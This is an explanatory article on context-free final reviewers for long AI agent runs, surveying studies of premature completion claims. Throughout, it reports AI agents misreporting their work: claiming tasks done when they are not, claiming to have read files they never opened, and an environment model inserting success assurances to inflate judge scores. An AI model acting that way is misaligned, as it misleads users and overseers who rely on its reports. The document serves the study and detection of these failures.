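# Context-free final review of long agent runs: why a fresh reviewer checks whether the task is done

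## What is a context-free final review?

A context-free final review is a last check on an AI agent's work by a reviewer that took no part in the work and cannot see how the agent did it. The reviewer is usually another instance of a language model. It starts from an empty conversation, reads the task, opens the files or other results that the agent left behind, and decides whether the task is complete. Builders of long-running agents use such reviewers because an agent that has worked for hours sometimes stops early and reports success anyway.

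*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to a new branch in the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent sent the work to the right place only after more questions and a failed second attempt.

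The agent's account was wrong, and a look at the pull request was enough to show it. But a reader of the account would have had decent reason to believe it, because the merge, the tests and the upload were all real.

### The parts of a run

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and chooses the next step. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, manages what it can read, and decides when a run ends. The model's *context* is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the context holds every message, every file the agent has read and every command output. Anthropic warns in its best-practices guide that one debugging session can fill the context with tens of thousands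 of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

The *execution history* is the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and statements during the run, along with the tool results. Researchers also call it the trajectory or the transcript. An *artifact* is anything the run leaves behind that someone can inspect, such as code, data, a figure or a report. A *completion claim* is the agent's statement that the task is done. If a requirement is still unmet when the agent makes that claim, this is *premature completion*. In the pull-request case, the test results were part of the history, the merged code was an artifact, and "Done" was a premature completion claim.

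Premature completion is not quite the same as a false statement about the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as giving a final response that contradicts the evidence in the agent's own context, whether or not the delivered work is correct. An example comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents. The model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, yet the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The delivered program may still work, so a checker needs the run's history to catch the false report. Context-free review is meant to catch premature completion, which a checker can detect from the task and the artifacts.

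### The question behind the design

In *Aion*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ask whether a result still looks complete without the account of how it was produced. Aion is a harness for forecasting and other time-series work. Its final reviewer inspects the artifacts as if it had seen none of the earlier work, and it may not rely on the main agent's claim that the task is finished.

Over a run, a long story of progress may build up, and early assumptions and small successes may then bias later judgments towards "done". We can call this supposed tendency *narrative momentum*. Zhan and colleagues give it as the reason for their design but do not measure it; their case study compares the whole harness with a bare agent.

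Aion calls this role a "minimal context reviewer", which is more accurate than "context-free" because a model with an empty context would have nothing to judge by. The reviewer still receives the goal, the original prompt and the rules of the harness, but it has no reason to trust the history.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) withholds more context than Aion does. It gives the reviewer only the artifact and a standard checklist, without the instructions that led to the artifact. A reviewer can then find a wrong number or a contradiction between two paragraphs, but can't judge whether the task is done. In the pull-request case, the code had been merged into the wrong place, and nobody could see that without knowing which pull request the developer meant.

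### Three kinds of review, and two things that are not review

People use similar words for several different arrangements, and the differences matter for reading the evidence.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What it can read | Its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent that did the work | The task, the artifacts and its own history | To judge |
| Fresh review with the history | A new model instance | The task, the artifacts and the history as a document | To judge |
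| Context-free review | A new model instance | The task and the artifacts | To judge |
| Compaction | The agent that did the work | The task and a summary of its history | To continue |
| Context reset | A new agent | The task, the artifacts and a handoff note | To continue |

Self-review is the easiest to set up, since it takes one more message in the same session. Course slides from UT Austin give a typical wording, "Review the change you just made", but note that the agent's earlier choices are still in its context, so "agreement is the easy continuation". A harness can also force the check. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built harnesses that, when an agent tries to finish, tell it to inspect its changes or run tests, or reject the completion and order it to keep working.

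This kind of rule is a *completion gate*, which keeps the run from ending until a check is done. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for gates where the agent checks itself, but the checker can be something else. In Claude Code, a user can set up a script that blocks the agent from stopping until the check passes, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system that turns mathematical literature into machine-checkable proofs, calls a separate review agent at its completion gate and adds the reviewer's objections to the working agent's context.

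A fresh reviewer, one that did none of the work, can still be given the working agent's account of it. In Claude Code, the /goal command lets a user set a condition for the end of the work. After each turn, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". Zhang and colleagues tested a similar reviewer, a critic that starts in a fresh context and then receives the task, the agent's changes and the full trajectory.

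In a context-free review, the reviewer does not see the agent's trajectory. Zhang and colleagues also have a version in which the critic gets the task and the changes and can run its own checks in the agent's workspace. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a similar review by a subagent (a helper model with its own context) that sees only the changed lines and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the changes.

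Self-review and context-free review differ in both who judges the work and what the judge knows. To separate the two effects, a study must also test a fresh reviewer who has the history. Often the model changes as well. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a single critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, for all seven coding models they tested. A context-free reviewer may also still see part of the agent's account, because the agent may write its summary of success into the files the reviewer opens.

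An Anthropic engineering post on agents that build whole applications reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator helps, but it too was lenient at first. Tuning it to be sceptical made the difference, and this was far easier than making the working agent critical of itself. If that is right, some of the benefit of a separate reviewer comes from its instructions and not from its ignorance of the history.

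Compaction and context resets solve a different problem, which is that long runs reach the context's maximum length. In compaction, a summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent continues. A context reset clears everything and starts a new agent, which continues from a structured note on the state of the job and the next steps. Anthropic's engineers adopted resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its limit, a habit they call "context anxiety", and compaction did not fix this. The habit largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode to argue that the assumptions in a harness become outdated as models improve, and the need for a final reviewer is another such assumption.

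Both techniques give the next worker an account of the earlier work. The compacted context in *FormaTheoria*, for example, preserves the "established results" along with the unresolved work, and a final reviewer checks whether those results are really established. A summary can even make a conclusion seem more certain than it was. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, follows an agent that had found a possible answer to a research question. The answer, a school called Emmanuel College, matched two of the clues and violated two others, so the agent did not accept it and searched for 31 more actions. The benchmark then started new runs from compacted versions of the same history, written by twelve models. Ten of these versions led mostly to early failure, after 2 to 22 actions. The two fastest submissions came from summaries that either had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained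 away the conflicting clues.

This is one case, and it shows only an association. It also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on narrative momentum, since the agent with the uncompacted history was more careful.

### Human precedents

People have long had others check their work. Song cites code review, scientific peer review and editing, and argues that these customs exist because people are biased towards their own work. Song proposes using a different session instead of a different person. A colleague has different training and tends to make different mistakes, whereas a new session of the same model may well overlook the same things twice. Song also rejects the comparison with an author who returns to a draft after a rest, because a model does not rest between sessions and only the information in front of it changes. Human reviewers often get the author's explanation along with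 the work, so these precedents support using a second reader more clearly than they support hiding the author's account from that reader.

### Why a completion claim matters

Few developers watch an agent step by step. Most hand over a task and later use the agent's report to decide what to accept and what to investigate. An agent that resumes the work in a later session relies on similar records. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was run on the older version, which was still live. Anyone who trusted the report would have left the fault in place.

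Anthropic's guide to Claude Code says, "Claude stops when the work looks done." If the agent has no check it can run, it can only go by how the work looks, and the user has to catch every mistake. A final reviewer is meant to move part of that job from the user to the harness.

Automatic graders also read completion claims, and developers may train models on the grades. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success into the tool results it predicted. Its scores from a model judge rose without any gain in accuracy. If a grader accepts completion claims without checking the work, training on its grades can teach a model to write more persuasive claims.

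### Three claims to test

The argument for a context-free final review combines three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

One claim is that agents report tasks as finished when they aren't. A researcher can test this by comparing those reports with the state of the artifacts, without a theory of why the agent stopped. The agent might have misread an instruction, stopped because it was near its context limit, as Sonnet 4.5 did, or learned in training that confident endings score well.

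Another idea is that the accumulated history helps cause an agent's wrong claims that its task is done. Song conjectures that "the production context itself" lies behind several known failures of self-correction, and Aion's design is based on a similar belief. Testing this requires keeping the artifact fixed and varying the history in the judge's context. A high rate of premature completion in long runs would not establish it, because long runs tend to involve hard tasks.

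Withholding the history from the reviewer may not help, even if history does bias judgment. The history also contains information, including which tests ran, on which version of a file, and what the agent tried and abandoned, so a reviewer without it may be more independent but know less. If withholding the history does help, the reason could be unrelated to narrative momentum. For instance, the reviewer has a shorter text to read. The most direct test is to give the same reviewer the same task and artifacts, once with the history and once without.

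## How often do agents report unfinished work as finished?

An agent can falsely report that a task is finished for several reasons. It may stop without checking its work, check the work but miss an error, find an error but fail to fix it, or report work it never did. These failures need different remedies. For example, telling an agent to run tests before finishing helps if it would otherwise have stopped without checking, but does little if it runs a weak test and trusts the result.

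### Do agents stop without checking?

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working at a computer's command line rarely report unfinished work as finished. Ten models each tried the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark three times. They all used the same harness, Terminus-2, whose basic instructions do not tell the model to test its work before submitting it.

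To study how agents check finished work, Luo and colleagues first identified when each run produced a *candidate solution*, the earliest state of the files and programs that could in principle be submitted for grading. A program had to be complete to count, but its answer could be wrong. Three language models read each run and marked the exact command after which a candidate first existed, and a majority vote settled most disagreements. All three chose the same command in 74% of runs, so the boundary is somewhat uncertain. The researchers then reran the recorded commands up to the boundary in a fresh copy of the task and applied the official grader. This showed whether the candidate was correct when the agent began to check it, which the agent did not know.

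In this study, *verification* means that the agent obtains outside evidence about whether the candidate meets at least one requirement. Running a test or listing a folder to see whether a file exists counts, but remarking that the solution looks correct does not. The study scores only the first round of checks, which ends when the agent changes something in response. The outcome is an error, no error, or no usable result.

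In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to fill two gaps in a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It filled both and ran a proof checker, which rejected one step. The model corrected that step, and the second attempt passed.

By this definition, which a single look at a file satisfies, agents verified their work in 99.53% of the runs in which they had produced a candidate. A completion gate that only required some kind of check would therefore have changed very little for these models.

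### How many errors survive the check?

The study has a separate measure for each stage. The values below are averages over the ten models.

| Measure | Definition | Mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Of runs with a candidate, the share in which the agent checks it | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | Of the checks, the share that give a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
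| Error detection rate | Of wrong candidates, the share in which the check exposes an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error-signal precision | Of candidates in which the check exposes an error, the share that are wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct pass rate | Of correct candidates, the share that pass the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Verification pass reliability | Of candidates that pass, the share that are correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
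| Repair success rate | Of wrong candidates with an exposed error, the share that end up correct | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

So 38.57% of wrong candidates survived the first round of checks. This includes a very small number of checks that gave no usable result.

A passed check is only weak evidence that the work is right, although a failed check is good evidence that something is wrong. This is partly because only about 32% of first candidates were correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 319 are correct, and 288 of those pass. The other 681 are wrong, but about 263 of them also pass, which makes 551 passes in total. A pass therefore raises the chance that the work is right from about 32% to 52%, close to the measured 51.52%. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose first candidates were correct only 12% of the time, just 29.75% of the candidates that passed were correct.

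The stronger models exposed a smaller share of their own errors, with a rate of 49.60% for GPT-5.5 and 69.75% for Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to catch.

Average accuracy rose from 31.93% for the first candidates to 57.34% for the final solutions. A rough calculation from each model's results suggests that repairs of errors exposed in the first round explain about 18 of those 25 percentage points, so agents must have later fixed some errors that got through that round.

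### Why do agents fail to repair errors they have found?

Agents repaired only about half of the errors that their checks exposed. They may not have noticed some of the errors they left unrepaired. The three annotating models had instructions to count an error as exposed whenever a check's output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked it at first. The study doesn't separate agents that overlooked the evidence from agents that understood it and wrote a bad fix.

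Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.98). This correlation is easy to overinterpret because final accuracy partly includes repair success, since each repaired error counts as a correct final solution. A model that is good at solving tasks is presumably also good at fixing its own attempts.

A training experiment by Luo and colleagues provides better evidence. They let a weaker "student" model work until it had a candidate solution, then handed the run to a stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2, and told it to verify the candidate, repair any defect and check again. They kept the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part. This method, called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, trains the student on how to check and repair its own kind of mistakes. In ordinary distillation, the student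 imitates complete runs by the teacher, whose mistakes may be quite different.

For three Qwen3.5 models, the method raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points, compared with 1.12 to 8.61 points for imitating complete teacher runs on the same tasks. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs outside the training tasks, where imitating complete runs lowered scores by 6.40 to 25.87 points and the method changed them by −2.20 to +4.27 points.

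The improvement between the first candidate and the final solution grew by 7.24 points. Part of the gain also came from better first candidates, whose accuracy rose by 5.50 points on average, although the training covered only what happens after a candidate exists. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may also affect earlier decisions.

### Do agents report work that they never did?

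The terminal study compares an agent's work with the task, but finding reports of work that never happened requires comparing the agent's report with its actions. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test in which a program can do most of this comparison. An agent has to review a collection of files, such as 100 code files in a security audit or 240 mathematical proofs, and describe the scope of its review. All the files together fit into the context of every proprietary model tested, so these models don't have to skip any for lack of space.

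For each file, the researchers collected the lines that appear in no other file. A file counts as "touched" if at least one of these lines appears in the output of the agent's tools. If none does, the agent has not read the file, and a claim to have read every file is false. This method doesn't require guessing what the agent intended, and it is generous because the agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing one line.

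A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files. It classified each incomplete review as an admission if the report disclosed the gap, an omission if the report left it out, or an overclaim if the report explicitly claimed a complete reading. The researchers ran this classification eight times for each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

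The twelve models were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model did five tasks twenty times, except Gemini, which refused the three tasks that involved code. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% were overclaims, 27.5% were omissions and 19.6% were admissions. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, by overclaim or omission, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

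In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports are true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had read lines from only 136 of them.

The researchers had planted serious defects in the files. Agents that reported an incomplete review as finished missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

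Agents can also overclaim when they delegate work to other agents. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The remaining incomplete reviews may have been those in which the main agent did not know that a subagent had skipped something. Smyth and colleagues also quote the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on the model's abilities and risks published with it), in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

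Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI check their own models for false completion claims. Anthropic scores such claims in its system cards for Sonnet 5 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from these cards. They also report that after o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews still misled the reader.

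### How often does a failed task end with a claim of success?

OverclaimBench tests whether an agent did what it reports, but a customer mostly cares about the result. If an airline's agent says it has issued a refund and the airline's database contains no refund, the customer has a problem, whatever steps the agent took. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and looks for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. In these runs, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task requires.

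Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%) ended with a false claim of success. In another 43.5% the agent acknowledged that it hadn't finished, and the rest were unclear. Advani classified the closing messages by phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and a human check of 200 runs matched the labels in 91.5% of cases. The rate of false success claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

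False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests this check as an explanation for the difference, but only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain that had it and may differ from the others in other ways.

A second set of runs doesn't require interpreting an agent's wording. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments or music, some agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out two agent designs that write "success" every time they finish, because their entries aren't real self-assessments.

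Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from true ones by reading the records of customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message. Three of the other four models also did better without the message, while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. Given the exact task specification, Sonnet scored 0.632. A simple program that had learned typical words and phrases from labelled runs scored about 0.83 on new tasks. Unlike a reviewer that inspects artifacts, the models could only read the record, so they could not check the database to see whether a refund had been made.

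### What do developers notice in practice?

All these results come from tests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 software projects. They looked for *misalignment episodes*, in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer objects. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 episodes, then reviewed its own findings for evidence and kept 16,118. Two experts examined a sample of 200 episodes and accepted 93%.

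Agents inaccurately reported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of an explicit instruction and misreadings of the developer's intent were more common. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the developer replied that it didn't. In about a quarter of these cases, the agent said it had met a condition the developer had set when it hadn't.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. One session can contain several, so at most about 18% of sessions had one that the researchers found. The true rate could be higher, because the method cannot find false reports that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without mentioning it.

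Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less common per user message, but a growing share of misalignment episodes involved inaccurate self-reports. Agents may be improving faster at coding than at reporting. However, the growth is not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Some of it could come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of episodes.

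### Why can't we compare the rates?

The studies count different events and divide them by different totals.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The first checks expose no error | Wrong first candidates | 38.57% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The report falsely claims a complete review | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The report falsely claims a complete review | All reviews | 35.9% |
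| Advani | The closing message falsely claims success | Failed customer-service runs | 35.6% |
| Advani | The closing message falsely claims success | All customer-service runs | 6.2% |
| Advani | The agent records "success" | Failed app runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | The developer objects to an inaccurate report | Misalignment episodes | 22.58% |

The rate of false success can look very different depending on which runs are counted. Advani's 616 false successes make up more than a third of the failed customer-service runs but only about one in sixteen of all the runs. The smaller figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its customers are wrongly told that a task is done, while the larger is more useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent that fails will admit it.

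The tasks also differ. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaims, so their rates describe demanding reviews, not agent work in general. The meaning of a false report also varies between studies. An agent can overstate what it has read and still deliver a good review, whereas an agent counted as a false success has failed the task but may believe it succeeded. The first row of the table does not count reports, because an agent that misses an error at first may still fix it before finishing.

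### Is the history to blame?

These studies strongly support the claim that agents report unfinished work as finished. None shows that the accumulated history causes this, because none varies the history while keeping the work the same. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success, which could produce false claims in short runs too. GPT-5.4 could not determine from the logs what caused about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports in the developers' sessions.

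Luo and colleagues' training method improved the agents without removing their history. The teacher took over with the student's whole history in its context and an instruction not to treat an earlier statement of completion as evidence. The trained student also keeps its own history when it works. An agent can evidently learn to check better under these conditions, but the experiment didn't include a checker that starts fresh, so it doesn't show whether that would work even better.

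The AppWorld results also don't clearly show false claims becoming more common as runs get longer, as one would expect if a long history were the main cause. The share of failures that agents reported as successes was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hard tasks, the averages were 51 and 34.

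## Why might a long execution history bias an agent's judgment of its own work?

When an agent decides whether its task is done, its context holds the task, the latest tool results, and every earlier remark that a test passed or a feature now works. Those remarks influence its judgment, often rightly, since a passed test is evidence that the code works. But several remarks may be based on a single observation, and even a true remark can be weak evidence that the task is done.

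In another case from Yang and colleagues, a service returned 100 search results by default. An agent raised the default to 20,000 and assured the user that a new search would bring up every serious finding. But the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never took effect. The history correctly records that the default is now 20,000, so anyone who reads it later, including the agent, may wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

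### How repeated assurances add up

Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. A judge starts with some odds that the task is done and multiplies them by a ratio for each independent piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the task is done, divided by the probability of seeing it if the task isn't done.

In a hypothetical case, a judge starts with even odds that the work is complete. The artifacts contain something three times as likely in unfinished work as in finished work, which lowers the odds to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The history also contains three assurances that the work is complete. The judge treats each one as independent evidence of 2:1 in favour, which raises the odds to 1/3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, a probability of about 73%.

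| What the judge counts | Odds of completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The artifacts | 1:3 | 25% |
| The artifacts and one assurance | 2:3 | 40% |
| The artifacts and three assurances, as if independent | 8:3 | 73% |

The verdict has moved from "probably not done" to "probably done", though the artifacts haven't changed. If all three assurances repeat one test result that the judge hasn't yet counted, the judge should count them as one, and the right answer is 40%. If the evidence from the artifacts already includes that result, the judge should give the assurances no weight.

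Most real reports are only partly independent of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. When the three reports from one source agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.27 if the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

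The prompts explained how the reports arose. The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the exact answer, with and without an instruction to count each source once. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies, which suggests that it had been overcounting them, but less accurate when they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already almost exact on independent reports, and the instruction made them worse. Double counting therefore isn't inevitable, and a blanket rule against it makes models discount real evidence. An agent that reads its own history has a harder problem than these models did, because nothing in the history marks which remarks come from the same test.

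Other experiments also have mixed results. Most models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) preferred whichever option came with more positive statements, treating the amount of evidence as a measure of its strength. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources, but that they adopted an error from an outside source more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible. An agent's own mistaken remarks presumably match answers it finds plausible, since it wrote them.

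### Is a settled agent a biased one?

The arithmetic shows that a history can mislead a judge. Narrative momentum is the further hypothesis that accumulated accounts of progress actually push agents towards declaring a task done. Zhan and colleagues describe the danger as "mistaking a coherent story for sufficient evidence". However, an agent may also become more confident because it has gathered good evidence.

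One cannot tell whether an agent is right by how settled it is. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measured how similar a model's internal states were when it reached the same step in repeated runs. More similar states were associated with steadier behaviour, but correct runs and confidently wrong runs could look equally stable. Much of the similarity arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence.

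The hypothesis also combines several mechanisms. An agent might seek only evidence that it is right, judge its own writing too leniently, check less because its context is full, or build on an early mistake. Researchers have tested each mechanism to some extent, mostly outside long agent runs.

### Do models look for evidence against their own conclusions?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tests for it with a game that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit. In Wason's version, the numbers were 2-4-6 and the rule was any increasing sequence. A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 gets a yes and learns almost nothing.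 Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the hidden rule but not the player's guess.

The researchers measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across eleven models, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Reasoning modes also raised success, but not by making the models test their guesses harder.

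Prompts that told the model to try opposites, or to work on a rule and its complement together, raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. Results without reasoning were mixed.

An agent that tries its program only on inputs it expects to work would behave similarly, which could explain some of the wrong solutions that pass an agent's own checks. But the game tests how models choose evidence, not how they interpret it, and Jhaveri and colleagues leave debugging and tool use to future work. A fresh reviewer could make the same mistake. Because it has been sent the work for a final check, it may assume at first that the work is finished and then look only for confirmation.

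Training can also reduce the bias, even when the history stays in context. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number-game moves it had made under the "opposites" prompt. They then gave it difficult mathematics problems, told it when an answer was wrong, and let it retry up to five times with its failed attempts still in context. It solved 60% of the problems from one competition, up from 33% before the training. A larger model improved less, and its gain wasn't statistically significant.

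Song also blames anchoring, in which the first answer has too much influence on later judgments. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a related correlation in small models, between the strength of a model's initial belief and features of the reasoning it then wrote.

### Are models lenient towards their own text?

A model might overlook an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the error is in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

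Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the error is its own to its success rate when the error is the user's. If a model reaches the right answer in 20% of cases with its own errors and 80% with the user's, the blind spot is 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Many of these models could correct "1 + 1 = 3" in a question but failed to correct it in their own answer.

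This number is weak evidence about current agents. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, where they did slightly better on errors in their own replies. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let Tsui write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Two remedies reduced the blind spot without removing the error from the context. Training one model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

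The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when they saw those errors in a user's message. This range is a lower bound on the share of those errors they had the knowledge to fix.

More recent evidence is less reassuring about reasoning models. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate finished actions, such as a software patch or a risky use of email. Each model saw the same action either in a user message in a new context or as its own earlier output in a conversation. The models often rated the action more favourably when it appeared as their own output.

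The researchers measured how reliably the ratings separated software patches that pass the tests from those that fail. A score of 1 means every passing patch outranks every failing one, and 0.5 means guessing. The score was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

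Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new context made little difference. In the coding tests, the bias also mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch, even if the patch appeared in the rating model's own turn. Tsui, by contrast, found a large effect from errors the model had never made. The two experiments may well concern different habits: continuing from a mistake and approving finished work.

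Khullar and colleagues tested only short exchanges. One earlier turn was enough to produce the bias, so it doesn't require a long history. This finding supports moving the review to a new context, but it doesn't show that the bias grows as reports of progress accumulate.

### Does a full context make agents check less?

The length of a history could matter even if its content isn't persuasive. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or together with a second problem. With other material in the context, the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problem. On olympiad mathematics problems, adding the Shakespeare passage lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's from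 82.8% to 80.3%.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking. In an analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, on different mathematics problems, putting the Shakespeare before the problem shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%. The researchers then took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no extra text and in 46% with 16,000 extra tokens. With the extra tokens, it also used words like "wait" and "but" about half as often.

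The reasoning so far is identical and only the surrounding context changes, so the extra text must have caused the earlier stop. The experiment used mathematics problems, and an agent that can run tests may behave differently. If the effect does carry over to agents, it supports keeping the context short. It isn't evidence of narrative momentum, because the extra text was a Shakespeare play, which contains no claims of progress.

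A long context may also cause an agent to lose track of requirements. Song cites research in which models gave too little weight to the middle of long inputs. If agents do the same, they may be more likely to overlook a condition the user adds halfway through than the original task, which comes at the start. Keeping count of what remains may be a separate weakness. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to process items and keep a running count while researchers inserted extra blocks of text. The extra text harmed the count far more than the processing of each item. An agent with this weakness could do every step properly and still be wrong about how many steps are left.

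In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark that builds long tasks out of smaller skills, agents in a research setting completed fewer rounds of work on average as the task demanded more. They also increasingly stopped with much of the work undone and much of their tool allowance unused. But larger tasks differ from small ones in more than the length of the history, so these results don't show whether the longer history is the cause.

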